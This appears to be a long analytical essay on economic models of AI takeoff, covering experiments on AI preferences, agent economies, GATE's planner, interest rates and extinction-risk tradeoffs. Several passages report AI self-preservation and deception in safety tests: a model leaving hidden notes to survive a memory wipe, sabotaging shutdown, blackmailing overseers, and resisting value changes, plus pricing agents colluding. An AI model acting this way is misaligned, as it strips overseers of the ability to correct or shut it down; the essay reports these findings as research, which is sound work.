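In a growth model, agents act on their preferences. Wang and colleagues tested whether AI models do the same by having them choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, then do the version they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing, the AI models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

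Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents needn't share people's dislike of work, because developers can design them not to shirk. The tedium result suggests that this doesn't happen by default. But a model that picks the shorter of two tasks may still do a tedious task well when its owner assigns it, so the result is only a mild problem for economists who treat AI as capital.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund some cause if the work won a competition. Judges, who were also language models, compared pairs of results without seeing the promises:

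| First prompt compared with second | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|
| A cause the model ranks high, compared with one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The models were capable of better work, but offering them a reward they preferred didn't make them do it. A system that responds to instructions but not to rewards is more like a tool than an economic agent. It would also be a poor partner for the contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose, which work only if AIs act to get what they value.

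However, the rewards were imaginary, and a model might treat a sentence about a sponsor as irrelevant. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a longer task that leads to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

Behaviour can also mislead researchers about preferences. An AI that contributes nothing to a shared fund may care only about itself, or it may fail to look beyond the next round. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with faults such as planning only a short way ahead and repeating the last move. It used three games, about shared funds, shared risks and shared resources, and 15 standard tests of preferences. Preferences measured by the standard tests didn't reliably predict play in the games. A description fitted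 to one game did help predict play in the others, so the language models had tendencies that carried over between games, which the standard tests often missed.

### How human the choices are

Some AI choices shift in the same direction as people's. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes language models choosing whether to buy a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it after a cue about pleasure as after a cue about practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat increased premium choices by 248% compared with describing it as a normal purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account increased them by only 36%, although similar changes affect people substantially.

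Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which adding a month to a short wait matters much more than adding a month to a long one. People tend to discount this way too.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n if the money arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, because the later sum is worth only $982 to it. Yet it prefers $1,080 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24 months. Two years later, it will reverse that choice and prefer the $1,000. The AI in Growiec and Prettner's model discounts at a constant rate and never reverses its plans like this. If an AI that owned machines discounted hyperbolically, it might repeatedly plan to reinvest more next year and then put it off.

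The resemblance between AI models and people has limits. Khan and colleagues told five models to answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from human answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. A better prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models show biases in tasks about preferences but answer more rationally in some tasks about beliefs. Economists could use a known human bias to guess the direction of an AI's bias, but they would have to measure the size of the AI's bias.

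### Exchange without instructions

In most experiments on AI agents in markets, researchers supply the market and tell each agent whether to buy or sell. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) did neither. It put six identical agents, based on either GPT or DeepSeek models, into each of 24 small worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and a little more each time it used its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could talk, vote and give energy to one another, but nobody told them to trade, lend or share.

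In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy. Thirty-four of these went to agents that lacked the energy for the next day's charge, and 32 of those 34 gave the recipient enough to cover it. Agents also made loans and, in a few cases, traded votes for access to puzzles. There were no transfers in two of the 12 worlds or in a separate world without puzzles, although agents in the separate world exchanged messages and managed a shared supply of resources.

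Zhang and Shang's agents responded more to consequences than to wording. Removing the instruction to survive barely changed how often they helped one another. Making energy irrelevant to survival reduced transfers from 41 in the matching worlds to one, though the agents still competed for puzzles. This may help explain why Zhou and Ackerman's rewards failed, because a sponsor's promise changed nothing for the model, whereas energy determined whether an agent could continue.

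The experiment shows that AI agents can develop exchange without a script, but they may have drawn on their training rather than invented it, because language models are trained on a lot of text about loans and elections. The experiment also provides little evidence about growth. The 72 agents in the main worlds lasted about 11 days on average and produced 944 units of energy, compared with the 2,736 they started with. They couldn't use energy to build more agents or better tools, which is what drives a takeoff in most economic models.

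AI agents can also undermine competition without being told to. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues in which independent pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level. Assad and colleagues found evidence of the same thing at German petrol stations. One explanation is that an algorithm tries undercutting its rivals, does badly at first and stops trying it. Hanson's prediction that wages fall to the cost of hardware depends on sellers undercutting one another, so it could fail even with many separate AI sellers.

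### Why renaming people as AI is not enough

An economist could respond to the evidence of consistent choice by keeping existing models and relabelling some of the people as AI. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue carefully for something close to this in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*. They treat an AI adviser as an agent with its own information and preferences, but its preferences concern only the conversation, and the user makes the final decision. An adviser rewarded in training for seeming helpful may stress surprising facts and leave the user no better off, without stating anything false. This approach works well for chatbots but less well for agents that spend money on their own.

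Hadfield and Koh argue against relabelling. They think there is too little evidence on AI behaviour, and they expect findings about one generation of models to go out of date. Their argument about markets is stronger, because it would hold even if AI systems differed only slightly from people. If every seller sets its price at 90% of the average price plus $1, the price settles at $10. If AI sellers add $1.10 instead, it settles at $11, so a 10-cent change in how sellers set prices raises the market price by $1.

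Shared mistakes have a similar effect. If a thousand AI shoppers are copies that all overvalue a product by 10%, their errors distort the price instead of averaging out. Errors wouldn't average out in a research team of copies either.

Hadfield and Koh also describe abilities that AI agents have and people lack, such as reading another agent's code. Suppose two AIs play one round of Salib and Goldstein's game, in which each chooses peace or attack. Each runs a program that chooses peace if the other's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise, so both get the peace payoff of 3,000. If one AI switches to a program that always attacks, the other detects the change and attacks too, and the AI that switched gets only 1,000. Peace is therefore stable without courts or repeated trade.

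Publishing their code would help AIs cooperate with one another more than with people, who can't do the same. It would also be hard with today's models, because reading a neural network's weights reveals little about how it will behave, and each side would need proof that the other was running the code it had shown.

An AI might also edit its memory. A negotiating agent that deletes the highest price its owner would pay can't reveal it under questioning. In a safety test, Anthropic's Claude expected to have its memory wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies. Game theorists find agents with edited memories difficult to model because such agents may not know what has already happened in the game.

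An AI or its owner might change the AI's preferences to gain an advantage. For example, two owners whose agents are negotiating how to divide $100 could each make their agent strongly dislike any offer below $60. Each choice makes sense if the other agent is flexible, but if both owners do this, the agents won't reach a deal. Economic models usually take preferences as given, so they can't represent this competition unless they include an earlier stage in which someone chooses the preferences.

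### Whether the behaviour will persist

Developers can already choose some of an AI's preferences. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's attitude to risk with the formula

utility = return − β × (return² + risk²),

where a larger β means more caution. Their estimates of β range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one fund has an expected return of 6% and a risk of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a risk of 30%. The formula predicts that Qwen will choose the riskier fund and Ministral the safer one. By training an open model further, Buchanan and Foster gave it levels of caution that they had picked in advance. A growth model that treats an AI's caution as a fixed trait may therefore be describing a setting that its developer can change.

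Training can also change more than the developer intended. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then suggested hiring an assassin to someone who had trouble with their spouse, which it hadn't done before. They also cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests were staged, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but they do show that a modeller can't infer an AI's goal just from the task its developer trained it to do.

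The best evidence about future systems is that more capable models make more consistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had preferences more similar to one another's and were more opposed, in their stated choices, to future changes in their own values. If these trends continue, the AI systems in a takeoff will be more like the utility maximisers in Growiec and Prettner's model than today's systems are.

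That is a long extrapolation. The most capable models in Wang and colleagues' tests were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In a takeoff, AI systems would help design and train their successors, perhaps by methods that make today's trends irrelevant. They would also control large resources for long periods, while most of these tests involve only one short choice at a time. Researchers could better approximate the conditions in the economic models by giving successive AI systems control of the same budget for months, letting them reinvest what they earn, and checking whether each one keeps to the preferences it showed at the start.

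## How the models represent households, investors and planners

Takeoff models simplify people at least as much as they simplify AI. Many contain a single household that owns everything, knows the future and never changes its mind. These simplifications affect the forecasts because people's saving funds the machines and their attitude to risk determines whether building them is worthwhile.

### A household that plans ahead

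In the example economy that could build its own labour, people always save 25% of output. Economists more often assume that the household, like the AI in Growiec and Prettner's model, chooses consumption at every future date to maximise total utility, discounting the future at a rate ρ. The usual formula for utility has one parameter, relative risk aversion, written γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to the household if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The case where γ is 1 is called logarithmic utility, because utility is then log c plus a constant, where c is consumption per person.

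Planning changes the example economy drastically. These are the results once machines do nearly all the work, for a household that discounts the future at 3% a year:

| How the household saves | Share of output saved | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 25% | 7.8% |
| Plan with γ = 1 | 92% | 42% |
| Plan with γ = 2 | 47% | 19% |
| Plan with γ = 3 | 34% | 12% |

The technology is the same in every row. Machines earn 46% a year after depreciation, and a household with logarithmic utility responds by consuming only 8% of output. Economists have never observed how a whole society responds to a safe return that high, so the formula extrapolates from choices people made when returns were a few per cent.

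To plan, the household also needs a forecast. Modellers often assume perfect foresight, meaning that the household knows the whole future path of technology. This assumption does little harm when growth is 2% every year, but it matters much more in a takeoff, because the household must make sacrifices now for returns of a kind nobody has experienced.

Some modellers also simplify by having a benevolent planner allocate all output on the household's behalf. Private investors would reach the same result as the planner if markets were competitive and complete and nobody's choices had side effects on others, but those conditions are doubtful in an AI boom.

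Representing everyone as a single household, as Korinek and Suh do, also hides inequality. Suppose two people each consume 50 units, and AI raises one person's consumption to 190 and cuts the other's to 10. Average consumption doubles, so a representative household is much better off. But if both people have logarithmic utility, their average utility falls.

### GATE's planner and the $25 trillion

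Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines all three simplifications in a detailed model of AI development. Its planner divides world output among consumption, computer hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also splits computing power between training AI and running it, and decides which tasks human workers do. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

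In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power it takes to automate each task, and that enough computing power will automate all of them.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. They say the figure is so large because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that by doing their work. If AI captured all of it, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth about $25 trillion.

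Actual spending on computing in early 2025 was about 0.2% of world output, judging by Epoch AI's comparison, which puts 10% of world output at about 50 times that level. The planner invests over 100 times as much as the world actually did. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners planned to spend on the Stargate data centres is only 2% of the planner's budget for one year.

### Foresight, frictions or disagreement

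GATE includes some frictions by default, since expanding the stock of chips quickly costs more than expanding it slowly. Users can also switch on two additions that make investors more cautious. The first makes research seem only a tenth as productive, because a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks.

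| | AI investment in 2025, as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| Planner with perfect foresight | 24% |
| Research seems a tenth as productive | Almost unchanged |
| The planner is also unsure about automation | About 15% |
| Actual spending on computing | About 0.2% |

Together, the additions remove nine percentage points of the gap but leave investment about 75 times too high. Uncertainty may still be important, because even the "unsure" planner gives full automation a 50% chance, and an investor who thought the chance was 1% might not invest at all.

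A planner also controls all the money and acts on a single forecast, whereas real investors disagree. Suppose people who control 1% of world output shared the planner's forecast, couldn't borrow, and invested 24% of what they controlled. If everyone else ignored AI, total investment would be 0.24% of world output, close to the actual figure. Disagreement could account for the whole gap between the planner's investment and actual investment, though nobody has measured how much it does explain.

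There is good evidence that most people expected too little from AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

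Economic forecasts were much closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Errors this small can't justify investing 100 times as much.

Part of the gap must therefore come from GATE itself. By default, it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots. GATE's planner therefore has perfect foresight of a future that the model's developers don't expect.

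Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they acknowledge that investors may know something the model leaves out. I think it is weak evidence, because the model assumes that full automation is possible, which many investors doubt. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, adds that private investors ignore benefits to others but also harms, including political instability and losing control of weapons. Companies may also overinvest in a race to become a monopoly. GATE's correction for research covers only the benefits that companies fail to capture, so it can't show whether investment is too low overall.

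### Inferring expectations from interest rates

GATE has no interest rates, so nobody can check its forecasts against the bond market. Other economists have used interest rates to work out what investors expect from AI. For a household that plans ahead, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

ρ + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction.

People who expect to be much richer, or who think they may not survive, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that beliefs about AI should therefore affect even assets with no direct connection to it, such as US Treasury bonds.

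In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning to treat market prices as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In the essay that became the paper, they observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

Low rates are better evidence against confident forecasts than against cautious ones. Suppose there is some chance that, within 30 years, AI will either make everyone vastly richer or kill everyone. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner in either case. The standard formula then gives the most that this chance can add to the 30-year interest rate:

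| Chance of either outcome within 30 years | Largest increase in the interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4.6 |

An increase of 0.35 points would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or an ageing population. So investors in 2023 could have taken AI seriously without a visible effect on interest rates, but they probably did not share the expectations of GATE's planner.

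The formula also depends on what the extra income would buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly produces more of today's goods, an extra dollar will be worth less in the future. If it makes new things possible, such as extra decades of healthy life, an extra dollar might be worth more. People would then save more, and interest rates could fall.

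The same belief about AI can lead to quite different interest rates, depending on which households expect to gain. A worker who expects AI to cut wages has a reason to save more now, which pushes interest rates down. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), competition for wealth pushes them up. Once AI takes over human work in this model, households receive shares of the AI labour according to their wealth at the time. Owning capital beforehand therefore brings a benefit beyond the rent it earns, so people will lend their money only at a high rate. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

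### How the shape of utility sets the acceptable risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how much better life is than death and on how quickly extra consumption stops improving life.

Jones bases the first of these on American estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, compared with average consumption of about $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption. Set the utility of death at 0 and of life today at 6, and suppose AI multiplies consumption by ten if it goes well. A person should accept a risk p of death if

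(1 − p) × utility with AI > 6.

With logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3, so utility with AI is 8.3 and the highest acceptable risk is 28%. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 today. It rises only to 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk is 13%. The same calculation gives these limits for other gains:

| Consumption rises | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
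| 10-fold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

With γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7, so no amount of wealth can justify a risk above about 14%. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can justify any risk short of certain death. Jones and many other economists find this implication unappealing.

Jones's own limits on acceptable risk are mostly lower because his model economy grows by 2% a year even without AI, so AI adds less. If AI raises growth to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is about 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with γ = 2 and 1.9% with γ = 3. Even infinite consumption raises the last two limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts far less risk in the comparable case because it starts much closer to the ceiling on utility.

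Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29% with γ = 2 and 26.5% with γ = 3. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the distant future can even accept more risk, because many future generations would live longer too.

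A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreement about these risks. In a simpler version of Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 2% chance of extinction each year. With γ = 2, a person with average consumption would refuse to use AI. Someone with half the average would use it until their consumption had risen by 71%, accepting a total extinction risk of about 10%. Someone with twice the average would refuse even if the yearly risk were only 1%. A decision made for the average person can therefore be too cautious for poorer people or too reckless for richer people.

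These figures shouldn't be read as a safety standard. They value a year of life at $250,000 because a typical life is valued at about $10 million, which means that people want about $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Jones's formula extrapolates from such choices to risks hundreds of times larger. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

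### When workers and owners save differently

The separate saving rates in Edhan and Hellman's model matter because workers' savings fund part of the investment that automation needs. Automation that replaces workers can therefore reduce this funding.

Edhan and Hellman use the term "breakaway" for the point at which owners' saving alone can pay for continued automation. For example, suppose continued automation costs 15 units a year, workers save 10% of their income and owners save 30%:

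| | Before | After further automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 45% |
| Saving by workers | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Saving by owners | 12.0 | 16.2 |

Owners can't pay for automation on their own before the change, but they can afterwards, even though output has fallen. Edhan and Hellman show that this is possible in general, because a shift of income towards people who save more can raise total saving even when output falls. In a model with one household and one saving rate, saving would fall with output.

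If owners saved only 5%, total saving would fall from 8.0 to 7.1, reducing the funds available for further automation. Breakaway therefore depends on how much owners save as well as on what AI can do. Breakaway doesn't determine what happens to workers. In Edhan and Hellman's model, total labour income can fall because fewer jobs need people, while average income in the remaining jobs stays the same or rises.

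Ownership is already very unequal in the United States. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites Gini coefficients, which run from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. As income moves from wages to capital, its distribution will become more like that of wealth unless governments intervene. The three economists think the most effective policies would give everyone a share of capital, or a basic income funded by taxing it.

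### Whether output would lack buyers

People often argue that companies can't replace all their workers because nobody would be left to buy their products. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) turns this argument into a model in which companies replace workers with AI, so wages fall and people spend less. Weaker sales reduce profits, which pushes companies to replace more workers. New kinds of jobs can stop this cycle if they appear quickly enough. Chen describes the model as a stress test, not a forecast.

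In the model, workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do. Suppose workers spend 80%, owners spend 20%, and output is 100. If wages fall from 60 to 40, consumption falls from 56 to 44. Companies and the government must then buy 56 units instead of 44 for everything to be sold. If they kept buying only 44, companies would cut production until output settled at about 79, which would be a deep recession.

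If owners invest the income they don't consume in data centres and power stations, that spending replaces the consumption lost when wages fall. A takeoff needs a huge amount of such investment, so a shortage of buyers is least likely when automation is advancing fastest. Falling wages therefore leave output unsold only if people try to save more than companies want to invest, and neither lower interest rates nor government spending closes the gap.

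Chen's equations for the spiral describe how consumption responds to wages but include no rule for investment, so they can't show whether investment would make up for lost consumption. The stability argument also contains a mistake. The text says that fast replacement of workers makes the economy unstable, whereas the formula implies that it makes the economy more stable. GATE, by contrast, can't produce a shortage of buyers because its planner directs all output to some use.

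Chen's argument is more convincing about the short run. The top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI could take over. Lenders have issued about $13 trillion in home mortgages, partly on the assumption that such incomes are stable. If many of these workers lost their jobs within a year or two, defaults could cause a recession even if investment eventually replaced the lost consumption.

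### Preferences that AI could change

All these models take people's preferences as given. The preference parameters γ and ρ stay the same even if a household becomes richer or poorer. Kulveit argues that this assumption could fail once AI is much more capable than people, and compares people's position to that of a five-year-old with parents.

Kulveit suggests that adults may need protection from advanced AI similar to what the law gives children. Parents can change what a child wants, sometimes through pressure or manipulation, but often just by pointing out consequences or offering new experiences. Children also tend to adopt their parents' religion and loyalties, and they know too little to protect their own interests, so the law shields them from some kinds of influence. If adults needed similar protection from AI, economists could no longer start from the idea that each person is the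 best judge of their own interests.

The comparison makes it plausible that a large gap in ability would let AI influence what people want. It is a poor guide to how strong that influence would be, for several reasons:

- Parents have power over a child partly because they control the child's food, home and company. An AI that only gives advice has much less control.
- Clever parents still fail to make children like vegetables, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee influence.
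- A child usually has one or two parents, whereas an adult could ask a rival AI for a second opinion. This helps less if the rivals are copies or share the same bias.
- Most parents want their child to do well and eventually become independent. An AI might have no such aim, which makes the comparison too reassuring in this respect.

Even a modest change in preferences would create a problem for the planner. Suppose conversations with AI make people less cautious, so that γ falls from 2 to 1. The highest risk of death they would accept for a tenfold increase in consumption then rises from 13% to 28%. If AI offered this increase at a 20% risk, people would have refused it before the conversations and would accept it afterwards. A benevolent planner is supposed to give people what they want, but the model has no rule for choosing which of the two preferences should count.

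## When an analogy with people can support a conclusion

Models of AI takeoff often include households that foresee the whole future of technology, which no real household can do, and AI systems that care only about paperclips, which no AI system does today. Economists have argued since the 1950s about what people can learn from models with false assumptions.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

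The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of unrealistic assumptions in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that no theory has fully realistic assumptions, so economists should ask only whether a theory's assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and should judge this by checking the theory's predictions.

One of Friedman's examples is the formula for an object falling in a vacuum, which covers about 16t² feet in t seconds. The formula is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air, but it is useless for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. By the formula, the ball would reach 800 feet per second in the first 10,000 feet, but air resistance keeps it slower. The air is thinner at that height than at ground level, so the assumption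 of a vacuum is more realistic, yet the prediction is worse. Friedman concluded that a theory should specify where it predicts well.

Economists have compared growth models with data from two centuries in which rich countries grew by about 2% a year, and the models have more or less passed that test. Nobody has observed a takeoff at 30% a year, so the models haven't been tested at that rate.

Friedman's test is still somewhat useful, because a prediction in his sense can be about the past, as long as the theorist didn't already know the answer. Economists could test a takeoff model on the Industrial Revolution, or on an occupation in which software took over most of the tasks. Neither is a close match, because machines mostly replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, and workers who leave one automated occupation can usually find other work, which might not be true in a takeoff.

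Past data can also fit more than one theory. Friedman pointed out that if a tax raises a product's price by exactly the amount of the tax, the market may be competitive, or it may be a monopoly with the right kind of demand. Similarly, a boom in data centres fits both a model of AI as capital and a model of AI as an agent, because their forecasts differ only later, when it matters whether people can take the resources back from the AI.

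Friedman also suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't try to do anything, but this hypothesis predicts quite well which parts of a tree have dense leaves. The explanation that more leaves grow and survive where there is sun gives the same predictions. Friedman preferred this second explanation because it belongs to a broader theory that has passed tests on many other phenomena.

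Economists can get this kind of indirect evidence for takeoff models by testing their parts separately, such as by measuring how firms respond to cheaper machines or how many AI agents can usefully work on one problem. But two explanations that give the same predictions about a tree's leaves in steady conditions can give different predictions when conditions change quickly, as they would in a takeoff. If someone built a wall beside the tree, a leaf that sought sunlight would move at once, while a leaf that had merely grown in a sunny spot would stay there in the wall's shade.

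Economists still disagree about how far Friedman's argument justifies unrealistic assumptions. The philosopher Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman's essay mixes ambiguous and inconsistent elements, which readers can combine into several different positions.

### Models as cases for comparison

*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2011) explains the use of false assumptions differently. It suggests that economists often treat a model as a case instead of a rule. A rule, such as "demand falls when the price rises", is supposed to hold throughout some domain, and exceptions count against it. A case is a single example of what happened in a market, a laboratory or a set of equations. An economist makes a prediction by deciding which cases the new situation most resembles.

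Their main example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that owners value their cars at between $0 and $10,000, and that buyers value each car 20% more but can't tell good cars from bad ones. At a price of $10,000, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only $6,000 to a buyer. At $6,000, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average car still for sale is worth only $3,600 to a buyer. This continues until nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

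Buyers know too little about quality in both Akerlof's model and Ely and Szentes' model, so comparing the two helps explain the problem. But Akerlof's conclusion that the market can collapse does not apply to Ely and Szentes' model, where the market keeps running while mutant machines spread.

Cases can also disagree without refuting each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In theory, if both care only about money, the first should offer almost nothing and the second should accept, but people in experiments behave differently. Gilboa and colleagues treat the theory and the experiment as two cases, and say the economist has to judge which is closer to the situation at hand.

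That judgement is difficult for an AI agent that bargains over computing power. It might care only about the payoff, like the player in the theory, or it might resemble the people in the experiment, since language models learn from human writing. Tests of how it bargains could settle the question, which can't be answered just from knowing that it is a machine.

Good analogies can connect situations that look nothing alike. In Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, two ice-cream sellers on a beach both end up in the middle, because a seller anywhere else would lose customers to a rival who stood slightly closer to the centre. Political scientists use the same model to explain why two candidates often adopt similar policies. The analogy works because voters choose the candidate whose policies are closest to their views, just as sunbathers choose the closest seller. It is weaker when a candidate's convictions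 keep them from changing their policies.

Gilboa and colleagues add that economists judge how well a model fits by looking at the steps of its argument as well as its assumptions. By this test, an analogy between people and AI supports a conclusion if every step leading to it also holds for AI. For trained models, Hanson's argument about wages passes where rival companies compete, but his hope that ems would respect people's property fails.

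This kind of checking is easier with a small model. A model with three participants can be matched to a ten-participant situation in 720 ways, and a model with ten participants in more than 3.6 million. Gilboa and colleagues think this helps explain why economists like models with few parts.

They present their account as a description of how economists think, without claiming that economists are right to think this way. The approach has a serious drawback. If a model is only a case, it can't be wrong as long as its mathematics is correct. Only the judgement of how similar the case is to the real situation can be wrong, and models rarely come with what they call a "user's manual". To make that judgement about a takeoff, economists have to compare an imaginary agent with an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

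Even a very unrealistic model can expose a bad argument. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) defend this use of theory in *Economics*. For example, Korinek's economy of machines refutes the claim that an economy can't possibly grow without human customers, even if it is an unlikely future, because it is a consistent example of an economy that does.

### Replacing one false assumption with another

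Economists can also find out which false assumptions a result depends on. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, distinguish three kinds of assumption:

- Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism that the modeller wants to study, and they should be roughly true.
- Galilean assumptions leave out other influences that probably matter, such as politics.
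- Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics manageable.

Economists make some assumptions only to keep a model's mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when they swap one such assumption for another, the mathematics probably produced it. The main result of Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region survived this kind of swap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Later models used ordinary transport costs and a different formula for consumers' tastes, and industry still gathered in one place when transport was cheap, firms had market power and large factories were much more efficient than small ones.

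The result did change when economists added a high cost of transporting food. Industry could then stay spread out in conditions where it gathered in Krugman's model. The difference pointed to a real influence that Krugman had left out.

The example economy that could build its own labour shows the same difference. Its production function was mostly a convenience, since growth hardly changed when equipment and labour could not substitute for each other. The assumption that machines could fully replace people mattered more, because growth stopped when half the labour had to stay human.

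An assumption that barely affects the answer to one question can determine the answer to another. For example, whether people own the machines affects growth much less than it affects how much people consume.

Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that agreement between models should make economists more confident in a result, provided the models' false assumptions are independent. Harris (2021) disputes this in *The epistemic value of independent lies* with an example about bathroom scales. If a person steps on several scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds, the person almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because that weight would cause every reading. Models don't measure anything in this way, so the truth of a conclusion doesn't explain why they agree on it.

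Odenbaugh and Alexandrova objected in 2011 that models are rarely independent enough, and Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) defended their own account in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*. The worry about independence is justified for takeoff models because most of them descend from the same growth theory. Agreement among ten such models is therefore much weaker evidence than ten separate observations.

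A more modest use of robustness analysis is still possible despite Harris's objection. If a result stays the same after a modeller replaces an assumption, the result doesn't depend on that assumption. In nearly all the models that Trammell and Korinek review, growth speeds up once machines replace workers well enough. This is good evidence that fast growth follows from that condition under many different formulas, but not that machines will meet the condition.

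### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

People also argue about AI using analogies without equations. In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticised most of the analogies used in the debate about AI risk. Writers had compared advanced AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, and a baby chimpanzee that might maul the people who raised it. Barnett thinks such comparisons give the impression of a detailed model of AI when there isn't one.

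Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for the feelings they produce. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee could have reassured listeners by choosing a golden retriever instead. Either animal can illustrate that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. He would rather see detailed arguments about how developers build and select AI systems. To estimate a probability from comparisons, someone would need to look for all the relevant cases instead of picking one.

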